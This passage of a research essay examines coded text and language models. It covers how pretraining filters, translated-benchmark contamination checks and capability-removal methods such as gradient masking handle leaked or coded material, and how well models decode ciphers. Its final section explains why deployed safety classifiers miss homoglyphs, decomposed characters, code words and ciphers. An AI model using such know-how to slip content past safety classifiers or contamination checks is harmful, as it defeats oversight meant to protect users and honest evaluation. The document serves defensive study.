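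GPT-2 could still translate a little when given a few example pairs in the prompt. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far a translation overlaps with a human one, it scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its dictionary equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several systems built to translate without paired examples, though the best such system scored 33.5. Translating into English is easier for a model like GPT-2 because it needs only to recognize enough of the French and can then rely on its fluent English.

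The French survived because the filter judged whole pages, and most of it was quoted on English pages. It was also unusually informative because some of it came with translations. The GPT-2 report lists sentences from the corpus that quote a French phrase and then give the English. Forum users who post a coded sentence and then explain it would create similar pairs of coded and plain text. Other models show the effect too. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between the amount of stray foreign text in an English corpus and how well the resulting model does in other languages.

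### Test questions in translation

GPT-2's French shows that a model can pick up a skill from a small amount of text. For coded text, it also matters whether a model can learn a fact in one form and use it in another. Research on benchmark contamination bears on this. Developers try to keep test questions out of training data because a model that has seen the answers will get an inflated score. They usually look for word sequences that match the test.

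Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, asked whether translated questions would get past such checks and still raise scores. They took two open-weight models and trained each further on the questions and answers of one benchmark, translated into one of seven languages. They then gave the models the original English test. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with all figures in percent:

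| Language of the leaked test | MMLU (many subjects) | ARC (science) | MathQA (maths) | MMLU answer text reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 73.3 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 | 2.4 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 | 2.4 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 | 4.8 |

The last column shows the results of a common contamination check, which measures how much of the original answer text a model can reproduce. The check detects the model trained on the English test, but it misses the models trained on translations, which score even lower than the clean model. Another check flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the roughly two false alarms expected by chance.

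The maths scores rose most, perhaps because translation leaves numbers unchanged. ARC scores fell in some languages, and Yao and colleagues suspect poor translations. European languages generally carried over to English better than Asian ones, possibly because they share more word fragments with English.

Models can also benefit from leaked test questions written in a different alphabet. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of test questions. English MMLU scores rose for all four, and rose further as the share of the test included went from 10% to 50% to 100%. Mistral 7B gained most, from 57.7% to 69.0%. Qwen gained least, from 55.3% to 58.1%, and Gemma went from just below the 25% expected from guessing to just above it. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage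 with each question, and Mistral's score collapsed when the whole test was included. These results are less surprising given that a memorized answer is of little use when the passage already contains it.

Both experiments used large, concentrated doses. Yao and colleagues trained their models to the point of memorizing the translations, so their scores don't show how much a model would learn from a few stray pages. But the experiments show that a model can learn the content of material a developer is trying to exclude, even from text that shares almost no words with it. However, the models could already read the languages involved, and a model may not be able to read a given code.

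### When the filter makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite GPT-2's French as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier scores each token for medical content, using the words on both sides as context. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

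They measured the effect by how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model to the filtered model's level of medical knowledge. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens with placeholders made training on medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, while filtering whole documents made it about 30 times less efficient. Token filtering could remove a coded comment from an ordinary forum thread and keep the rest of the thread, but only if the classifier recognized the comment.

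Rathi and Radford then tested what happens when the classifier is wrong. Their best one disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They made it worse by flipping a random share r of its labels, in both directions, which gives

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping one label in ten raises the classifier's error rate from 11% to about 19%. Models of up to 521 million parameters were retrained at each level of error. The first few additional errors did the most damage, and further errors mattered less once the classifier was bad.

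Their remedy was to lower the classifier's threshold until it flagged anything remotely medical. This throws out a lot of harmless text, but it removes a larger share of the medical text than of other text. A large enough model can recover its general abilities by training on what is left. However, at any given size, more aggressive filters also made models worse at everything else.

Coded text would produce different errors from random flips. Random flips are scattered, so a medical word that slips through usually has gaps around it where the filter caught its neighbours. A coded passage would probably get through in one piece, so it should teach more to a model that can read it. Lowering the threshold also helps only if the classifier gives the coded text a slightly raised score. It might for the misspelled bread recipe, but probably not for the one in ROT13.

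### Containing what gets through

A developer can try to confine what a model learns from text the filter misses to parameters that can later be deleted, instead of trying to catch everything. Gradient routing does this, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces an improved version called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little after each batch of text. The gradient is the calculation that determines which way to adjust each one, and by how much. SGTM controls which parameters each kind of text can adjust:

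1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main test this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. A classifier sorts the training data into text that is clearly about the subject, text that clearly isn't, and everything else.
3. On text about the subject, the model computes its gradients as usual, but the training program sets them to zero everywhere outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from this text.
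4. On text that is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
5. On everything else, the whole model trains normally. Any text that the classifier missed ends up here.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they learned.

The original form of gradient routing blocks the signal as it passes back through the network. This disturbs the training of other parameters, and some of the unwanted knowledge still gets into them. SGTM lets the calculation finish and then discards the unwanted adjustments.

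In the fifth step, most of the effect of missed text seems to go into the reserved part, even though nothing forces it there. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in the subject, it responds most to further text about that subject, labelled or not. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradients, and found that text about the unwanted subject adjusted the reserved parameters far more than other text did, even with the masking turned off.

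In the main test, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They hid a share of the Spanish stories from the classifier and compared SGTM with ordinary filtering. When the classifier missed even a few stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly with filtering but much more slowly with SGTM.

When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the number that leaked. To do as well, a filter could miss no more than about one Spanish token in 750. The share of the leak that models learned also fell as they grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

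SGTM makes training less efficient. With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. In a more realistic test, the researchers used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge. The labels were imperfect because articles about medicine or chemistry also contain biology. SGTM still left the model with less knowledge of biology than a strict filter that also removed those subjects. Restoring normal biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject for both SGTM and the strict filter, but only 13 million for a standard unlearning method applied after training.

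The hidden Spanish was just like the Spanish that the classifier found, so the reserved part of the model could easily recognize it. Lightly misspelled text on an unwanted subject might well end up in the reserved part too. Ciphers are harder to predict. If a model doesn't connect an enciphered passage with its subject, the passage may be stored outside the reserved part, but it probably doesn't teach the model much about the subject either. It would be more worrying if the model made the connection only later, after the passage had been stored there.

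The suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi tested in *DETER* depends even more on the classifier. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the documents that the filter removed. They point out that a classifier error therefore does harm twice. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the training data and is also left out of the suppression set, while a harmless document that it wrongly removes may also be trained against. They didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so they haven't measured how much these errors matter. They did find that suppressing web documents also made the models worse at predicting medical research papers and the answers to medical exams. Suppression might therefore also work on some documents that the classifier missed, but they had no coded documents to test this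 on.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence on scale is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering with the same imperfect classifier became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research that found the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model and its corpus grow. If unwanted knowledge behaves the same way, a filter's miss rate would have to fall as the corpus grows. Planting a hidden behaviour is quite different from teaching a subject, though, so I would give more weight to Rathi and Radford's direct measurements, at least within the range of model sizes they tested.

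### Leakage or generalization

A recent result from a much larger model is harder to interpret. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous Kimi model.

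The filtered model is still very good at hacking. One possible reason is leakage, where the filter missed some of the material because it was coded, buried in harmless pages or hard to classify. The other is generalization. Hacking draws on programming, knowledge of how networks operate and patience in finding bugs, and no developer would remove all of that from a model meant to write software. A model could learn these skills from permitted text and combine them itself.

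The previous model's score suggests that generalization accounts for a good part of it. Moonshot probably trained that model without removing cyberattack material. If so, a weaker model with the material did far worse than a stronger model without it. Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of a 57.5-point improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in many other ways, and a stronger model may also learn more from whatever leaked.

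A cleaner test would improve the filter step by step and retrain the model each time. If the remaining ability comes from leakage, the score should keep falling as the filter catches more. If it comes from generalization, the score should level off well above zero even with a perfect filter. Nobody is likely to do this at Moonshot's scale, but it would be feasible with smaller models.

The subjects in the other experiments probably differ in this respect. GPT-2 must have learned its French almost entirely from leaked text, because French vocabulary can't be worked out from English, apart from the words the two languages share. Specific facts about pathogens, which the *Deep Ignorance* filter targets, are probably closer to French than to hacking. Rathi and Radford draw a related distinction between knowledge and capability. Their classifier detects text about medicine, but some of the text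 that makes a model better at medicine may never mention it.

Catching more coded text can reduce only leakage, so a developer worried about a model's hacking skills might greatly improve the filter's recall on leetspeak and see very little change in those skills.

### Applying this to coded text

None of the experiments on leaks used coded text. They used French, translated exam questions, medical and biological text that a classifier had missed or mislabelled, and Spanish stories. Applying their results to coded text requires some assumptions, which are easier to see in a rough formula:

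effective leak = tokens on the subject × coded share × share missed × value of a coded token

The last term is how much a coded token teaches the model compared with a plain one. Suppose that a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 1 billion on an unwanted subject, that 1% of those are coded, that the filter misses 90% of the coded ones, and that a coded token is worth a tenth of a plain one. All these numbers are invented. The effective leak is then 0.9 million tokens:

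1 billion × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 million

If the same filter caught 98% of the plain-text tokens, it would still miss about 20 million, over twenty times the effective leak from coded text. With these numbers, a developer would do better to improve the filtering of plain text first. The two leaks become about equal when the filter catches 99.9% of plain text, or when roughly a fifth of the text on the subject is coded. Coded text therefore matters mainly when the filter is already very good or when people habitually discuss the subject in code.

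The formula wrongly treats all tokens on a subject as interchangeable. If a community shares certain information only in coded language, even a small leak could teach a model something that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

The value of a coded token is the least certain of these numbers. The translation experiments suggest it can be substantial when the model already reads the other form well. GPT-2's French suggests it can be above zero even when the model has seen very little of that form, especially if some examples come with an explanation. GPT-4o's trouble with its own spam tokens is a possible counterexample, since the model may have seen those strings many times and still couldn't give their meanings. If the model can't read a cipher at all, the value would be close to zero, and the leak would hardly matter however much coded text the filter missed.

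## How language models learn to read coded text

Language models can read coded text in two senses that are easy to confuse. Decoding means working out what a coded sentence in the prompt says. Learning from coded text means picking up a fact from coded documents during training and later being able to state it in plain language. Many studies have tested decoding, and capable models do it well with common codes. Studies of learning are fewer and newer, and most suggest that models learn surprisingly little this way.

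### Recognition, calculation and context

A model can get from a coded sentence to its meaning by three routes.

A language model may simply recognize a coded word. For example, "gr8" is so common online that a model can learn it like any other word, without connecting the 8 to a sound.

A language model may decode text by applying a rule to each letter. This works even for strings that nobody has written before, as long as the model has learned the rule and applies it correctly.

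A language model may also use context to work out what coded text means. In "The music festival starts at noon, so bring a placard", the word "placard" is a clue that "music festival" means a protest. A key to the code or a few decoded examples in the prompt can show the meaning more directly.

An experimenter can tell these routes apart by changing one thing at a time. If a model recognizes codes, it should be more accurate on codes that are more common in its training text, however simple their rules. If it calculates, it should do equally well on common and rare codes with equally simple rules, whether or not the decoded text makes sense. It should also improve when it can write out its working. If it depends on context, its accuracy should fall when the key or the helpful words are removed, and its mistakes should be plausible sentences with the wrong meaning.

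### The 25 shift ciphers

Shift ciphers suit this kind of test because there are 25 of them and they all follow the same rule, which is to move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode ROT13 by hand, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 13 from each, and add 26 if the result is below 1. Here is "ernql", from the enciphered bread recipe:

| Coded letter | Position | Minus 13 | Add 26 if below 1 | Plain letter |
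|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 5 | −8 | 18 | r |
| r | 18 | 5 | 5 | e |
| n | 14 | 1 | 1 | a |
| q | 17 | 4 | 4 | d |
| l | 12 | −1 | 25 | y |

With a shift of 12, "ready" becomes "dqmpk". A person who can decode text with a shift of 13 can also decode this, by moving each letter back 12 places instead of 13.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The test used 100 ordinary news sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts, and the prompt named the shift and included an example sentence with its coded version. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with ROT13 (a shift of 13). It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5, an earlier model,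 decoded 21% of the ROT13 sentences and none of the others.

The three shifts that GPT-4 could decode are also the three most common in C4. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on forums use a shift of 13 (ROT13) to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. ROT13 is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. This pattern suggests that GPT-4 recognizes shifts it saw often in training. Tokenization doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that its tokenizer keeps whole, so it had access to the letters.

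GPT-4's accuracy doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is. ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4, since ROT13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in texts about ciphers. Texts about ciphers may also be easier to learn from, because they tend to print the coded and plain versions side by side.

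Context played a part too. GPT-4's score on ROT13 fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The rule is the same, so pure calculation would give the same score. The researchers explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(plain text given coded text) ∝ P(coded text given plain text) × P(plain text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the code, and the second how likely that sentence is in general. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, only one candidate fits and the second factor doesn't matter. A model with a shaky grasp of the cipher gives wrong candidates some credit. Suppose that the right answer has a fit of 0.9 but is a one-in-a-million sentence, while a wrong one has a fit of only 0.01 but is a one-in-a-thousand sentence. The wrong answer then wins by about eleven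 to one. (These numbers are invented.)

The resulting mistakes can be very fluent. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A sensible-looking answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has decoded anything.

Rarity seems to matter less when a code changes only a little of each word. The same researchers compared Pig Latin with "Boar Etruscan", a version they invented that adds "-uv" instead of "-ay". GPT-4 wrote Pig Latin much better than Boar Etruscan. But when it decoded several real variants of Pig Latin, how common they were made no significant difference, because removing a strange ending is easier than producing one.

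### Writing out the working

The models in the 2023 results answered straight away, but a model can also write out intermediate steps first, which is called a chain of thought. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on words encoded with shift ciphers. With ordinary prompts it scored zero on most shifts, but when prompted to decode one letter at a time, it averaged 32% across all shifts. So GPT-4 could calculate the answers, though it made many mistakes.

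OpenAI trained its o1 model to produce such chains of thought routinely. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview the sentences GPT-4 had struggled with. It decoded 92% of the most predictable ones and 47% of the least predictable. On predictable sentences, it did about as well with the rare shift of 12 as with ROT13, but used far more reasoning tokens for the rare shift. On less predictable sentences, it did worse with the rare shift. o1 was evidently calculating, but a familiar cipher and predictable text still helped.

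Because o1-preview dates from September 2024, its scores are better treated as a minimum for current reasoning models than as an estimate of what they can do. The scores already rule out the common assumption that rarity alone keeps a model from decoding a cipher.

### Token inflation, Morse and Bacon

Many people also assume that models fail on coded text because its words are split into more tokens. A model has to piece these fragments together before decoding a word, and a longer input gives it more chances to mistake its position in the text.

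Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, measured both token inflation and accuracy. They encoded 501 harmless texts, including news headlines, medical advice and Shakespeare, with nine methods. The models had to identify the method themselves, with the help of one solved example for each. These are the results for seven of the methods, with accuracy given as the share of texts that a model decoded exactly:

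| Method | What it does | Tokens (plain = 1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | Shifts letters by 3 | 2.48 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 2.44 | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse | Uses dots and dashes | 6.90 | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon | Writes each letter as five As and Bs | 7.93 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail Fence | Reorders the letters | 2.28 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
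| Playfair | Replaces pairs of letters, using a key | 2.27 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vigenère | Changes the shift at each letter, using a key | 2.41 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Token inflation alone doesn't determine how hard a method is for models to read. All three models read Morse well, although it needs nearly seven times as many tokens as plain text, and none could read Playfair, which has the lowest token inflation. Playfair and Vigenère depend on a secret key that the models weren't given, so their failures on both aren't surprising.

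The failure on Bacon is more instructive, because Bacon needs no key and its rule is as simple as Morse's. "Egg" is ". --. --." in Morse and "AABAA AABBA AABBA" in Bacon. Bacon needs only 15% more tokens than Morse. Maskey and colleagues attribute the performance gap mainly to training data, in which Morse is plentiful and Bacon rare. They think a large increase in token count then makes an unfamiliar code harder to work out.

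That is plausible, but the comparison between Bacon's cipher and Morse code has two weaknesses. The benchmark's sample of Bacon text has no spaces, so a model has to count off groups of five letters across tokens of uneven length, whereas Morse normally has a space after every letter. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,536 tokens. The average Bacon text is 760 tokens long before decoding, so the limit may have left o4-mini, a reasoning model, too few tokens to write out its working. A newer model with a higher limit might do much better.

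The Caesar and Atbash ciphers both replace each letter with one other letter, and both inflate the text about 2.5 times, but Caesar is more common in training text. GPT-4o scored 90% on Caesar and 17% on Atbash, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 90% and 88%. These results would make sense if GPT-4o relies on recognizing familiar ciphers and o4-mini calculates the original text.

A model can get the gist of a coded text without decoding it exactly. GPT-4o-mini turned an enciphered sentence beginning "Patients with hypertension" into one beginning "patience with your expectations", but got the rest right, including the advice to monitor blood pressure. Without any solved examples, it decoded 41% of Caesar-cipher texts exactly, but its answers averaged 0.86 on a similarity scale where random guesses score about 0.19 and a perfect copy scores 1. The words it gets wrong may be the important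 ones, though, because technical terms are harder to guess from context than everyday words.

### A substitution that no model has seen

A model can't recognize a randomly chosen letter substitution, because no training text contains it. It also can't feasibly decode the text by trial and error, because 26 letters can be rearranged in 26! ways (about 2⁸⁸), compared with only 25 possible shifts in a Caesar cipher.

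A model can easily decode a substitution cipher when the prompt supplies enough solved letters. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model, with 9.5 million parameters, only on this problem. Each prompt used a new random substitution and listed coded letters with their plain equivalents. The model became more accurate as the list grew. It could also decode random strings of letters, though it needed more examples. It was only slightly better than a simple program that looked up pairs it had already seen and guessed the rest from letter frequencies. The experiment shows that this type of network can use a supplied key, but not that ordinary language models can break a cipher without one.

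In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case, although they were mainly interested in how models cope with unfamiliar languages. They scrambled the letters of ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, swapping vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. They then gave each result an invented name and presented it as a new language. Their main model was GPT-5.1, and they also tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

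When the models were given only the scrambled text, their English translations scored below 5 BLEU for every language, and most of the output was unrelated to the original. Explicit instructions to decipher the text first and then translate it didn't work either. The passages were whole paragraphs, which normally contain enough regularities for a codebreaker with a computer to recover such a substitution, so the models were failing to use information in the text.

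Word lists and solved examples helped the models understand the scrambled languages, but not write them. Even with this help, only 11.9% of the English translations scored better than the worst possible mark on a measure that counts errors. A nearly complete dictionary improved the results further. On other tasks, such as answering exam questions, the models did best when they translated the text into English first.

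Bafna and colleagues tested no model stronger than GPT-5.1 and left chain-of-thought prompting for later work. No one seems to have repeated the test with any of the stronger models released since. The task would also be much easier for a model that can write and run a codebreaking program. The result is a good measure of GPT-5.1's ability under those conditions, but it doesn't show that current systems can't do the task.

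### Facts learned in a cloned language

A model that decodes a prompt has the coded sentence in its context and can generate thousands of tokens to work it out. During pretraining, it only predicts the next token, and coded passages aren't labeled as such. It could become good at predicting ROT13 by learning which fragments tend to follow which, without learning how they correspond to English.

Experiments with cloned languages test whether models make that connection. The researchers make a second copy of ordinary English in which every token has a different number. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens and "bread" is number 4,021 in the first copy, it is number 69,557 in the second. The copies have the same grammar, meanings and word boundaries, but the model receives only the token numbers, and the copies have none of those in common. The second copy is in effect a cipher that replaces whole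 tokens instead of letters, so encoding a text this way doesn't increase its token count.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, mixed 2,048 invented facts into such training data, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared up to 1,000 times in each copy, in varied wording, and some facts appeared in only one. After training, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions and fitted a line to the results:

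accuracy in copy A = α + β_A × (times seen in A) + β_B × (times seen in B)

Their transfer score is 100 × β_B ÷ β_A, averaged over both directions. If seeing a fact once in copy A raises accuracy in copy A by 0.05 points, and seeing it once in copy B raises accuracy in copy A by 0.005, the score in that direction is 10%. The score is almost exactly the "value of a coded token" in the formula for an effective leak, which was a tenth in the worked example.

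| Training data | Model size | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English, no shared tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English, no shared tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| Two copies using the same tokens with different meanings | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies, 20% of each token's representation shared | 360 million | 8.6% |
| Two copies, 50% of each token's representation shared | 360 million | 82.7% |
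| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic in Latin letters | 360 million | −0.3% |
| English and Arabic, each Arabic word replaced by its English equivalent | 360 million | 12.6% |

Scores slightly below zero are noise and indicate no transfer between the two copies of English. The model learned both copies well but could not use facts learned in one when working in the other. Inside the model, the two sets of tokens had the same overall structure, but matching words were not aligned.

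The third row is closest to ROT13. Enciphered text uses the same 26 letters as English, so it splits into tokens that also appear in plain text but stand for something else there. Sharing tokens with different meanings was as useless as sharing none. Writing Arabic in Latin letters failed in much the same way, while matching words by meaning helped.

### Translating without sharing

One might expect a model that can translate between the two copies of English to share what it knows between them. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested something close to this by giving small models pairs of passages in which the same text appeared first in one copy of English and then in another. The models soon learned to translate, and their average loss on the second passage fell below 0.04, or a typical probability of about 96% for each correct token.

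Yet with most numbers of copies, this skill hardly improved the models' predictions within each copy, though it should have if the models had started to pool what they learned. Sharing began only when there were eight copies and translated pairs made up a large part of the training data. In a model with about a billion parameters, it began when pairs made up somewhere between a quarter and half of the data. With only two copies, the case that resembles plain and coded English, adding pairs made the larger model slightly worse.

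In a separate test, Howe and Wingate trained models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as short biographies and as questions and answers. When the two formats had separate tokens, the models could recall almost none of what they had learned in one format when asked in the other. Together, the translation and biography tests make it likely that a model can translate well and still fail to share facts, but neither shows this directly because the first measured prediction and the second measured recall of facts.

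The strongest reason to distinguish decoding coded text from learning its contents is that a model might be able to decode a cipher without having learned what most texts written in it say. Forum threads in which people post ROT13 and then explain it might teach a model to decode ROT13 very well, but they wouldn't necessarily make the contents of other ROT13 posts available in plain English.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

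Both of those studies split the training data evenly between the copies, but coded text is a tiny fraction of the web. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found that with two equal copies of English, training on both made the model worse at each. When one copy made up 90% of the data, the model did as well on the rare copy as a model trained only on that copy with about twice as much of it, and it began to represent matching words similarly.

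This is real evidence on the other side, but the benefit mostly went from the common copy to the rare one, as when a model uses its English to understand a code. For coded documents to teach a model facts it can use in English, the benefit would have to go the other way, and in the basic experiment the common copy gained nothing from the rare one. The researchers also measured general language ability, not knowledge of particular facts.

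A few words shared between coded and plain text may also help models learn to read the code. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), models that had learned a grammatical pattern in one copy of English hardly carried it over to a second copy with no shared vocabulary. When the two copies shared a small vocabulary, the models did carry the pattern over, but only late in training. This result may not extend to particular facts, because a fact may appear only a few times while grammar comes up in every sentence.

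Training on Spanish translations of exam questions raised models' English scores a great deal, which appears to contradict the results from the clones. But those models memorized the answers, and they could already read both languages before they were trained on the questions. A model that can read a code fluently before it is trained on coded facts might likewise learn more than the clones did.

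In much larger models, knowledge also transfers only partly between scripts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on local facts that probably appear online in only one or a few languages. The models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question used the same script as the language the fact came from. After the researchers controlled for script and for how well each model read the language of the question, whether the two languages were related made no significant difference.

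Part of the difficulty lay in matching names. When the researchers put the key name in its original script at the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. Training the models to reason about alternative spellings also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of question slightly. So the models had some of the knowledge but didn't retrieve it from the question as written. Similarly, a model might hold a fact that it learned in code and produce it only after rewriting part of the question in that code, though none of these studies tested this.

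### From clones to coded web pages

The evidence is strong that models can decode coded prompts, but weak and indirect that they acquire usable knowledge from coded documents. None of the experiments described here tested whether a model pretrained on leetspeak, ROT13 or misspelled text could answer plain-language questions about what that text said.

The value of a coded page probably varies a good deal from code to code. A page entirely in ROT13 is harder for a model than a cloned language, because the cipher also breaks words into irregular fragments. The clone results therefore suggest that the value of such a page is close to zero, well below the tenth assumed earlier. The page also contains about two and a half times as many tokens as the plain version, so counting tokens overstates the size of a leak.

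The lightly misspelled bread recipe is at the other extreme. Nearly all its words are unchanged, so a model can learn most of the page in the normal way. It might not learn that "sowerdoe" means sourdough. If it works that out from the sound of the word or from the mentions of flour and an oven, the page may be almost as useful as the plain copy. Leetspeak falls between the two, depending on how many words the writer changes.

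A model does not have to decode any letters to read a code word, but it can easily take the word literally and learn a fact about the wrong thing, such as a music festival instead of a protest. GPT-4o cannot explain many of the spam tokens in its own vocabulary, so even frequent exposure to a term may not be enough for a model to learn its meaning.

Researchers could use Gaber and colleagues' method to measure how well models learn from coded text. They would write the invented facts in each kind of code, mix them into a small model's training data at known rates, and then ask the model about them in plain English. The scores would show which kinds of coded text are most important for a pretraining filter to catch.

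## Why deployed safety classifiers miss coded text

A safety classifier has to judge coded text as it arrives, usually with far less computing power than the chatbot it protects. Its misses have three main causes:

| Cause | Software it affects most | Coded text it explains |
|---|---|---|
| The string no longer matches | Word lists and search patterns | Every kind |
| Familiar words become unfamiliar tokens | Small classifiers trained on clean text | Misspellings, leetspeak, homoglyphs, stray spaces, invisible characters |
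| The classifier lacks knowledge that the reader has | All classifiers, including large language models | Code words, most emoji, ciphers |

### Strings, tokens and knowledge

A word list is fast and predictable, but one that contains "protest" catches none of the six coded versions of "The protest starts at noon". Listing the variants soon becomes impractical. If each of the seven letters in "protest" had just two look-alikes, the word would have 2,186 coded spellings. Adding the code phrase "music festival" to the list would also flag messages about real music festivals.

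A trained classifier doesn't need an exact match, but it depends on what it has learned about the tokens it receives. In Chinese, for example, the character 加 ("add") consists of 力 and 口, so a writer can type the two parts side by side or use the Japanese characters カ and ロ, which look almost the same. A reader still recognizes the pair as 加 even though the classifier receives two unrelated characters.

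*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moderate Chinese posts altered in this way. Two people who saw 572 of the altered forms without context identified 99% of the original characters. Compared with normal spelling, the alterations raised the share of harmful posts the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of acceptable posts they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. Altering the words that mattered to the verdict hurt performance more than altering the words around them. Characters borrowed from other scripts were especially hard for models that received text instead of an image, which suggests that the unfamiliar character codes were part of the problem.

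After the spelling was altered, the models correctly judged only 75.7% of the posts they had originally got right. Overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so they must also have gone from wrong to right on many other posts. The altered spelling therefore made the models less consistent as well as more lenient.

Some kinds of coding cause more errors than others. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a small classifier misclassified 35% of texts when the coding disrupted spacing and syllables, and 27% when it respelled words by sound. Whether a classifier was trained on a particular coding can matter more than how much the coding changes the text. One guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) missed 67.5% of harmful requests when a letter substitution differed slightly from the one in its training data. After retraining, it missed 12.5%.

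The third cause is missing knowledge, which can make a classifier miss coded text even when every word is spelled normally. A classifier trained before people gave "music festival" its second meaning could not have learned that meaning. Decoding a cipher requires a rule, which a large chatbot may be able to apply when the small classifier screening its prompts can't. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that such a classifier has no access to the chatbot's internal representations. Even if the chatbot decodes a prompt, the classifier has only the coded string to go on.

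### The majority-understandable threshold

Algospeak has to fool software without losing its audience. In May 2026, Jan Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock of Stanford University published *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, which treats this as a measurable trade-off. As writers code more words in a sentence, software recognizes it less often, but fewer readers understand it. The researchers model the share of readers who still understand with an S-shaped curve:

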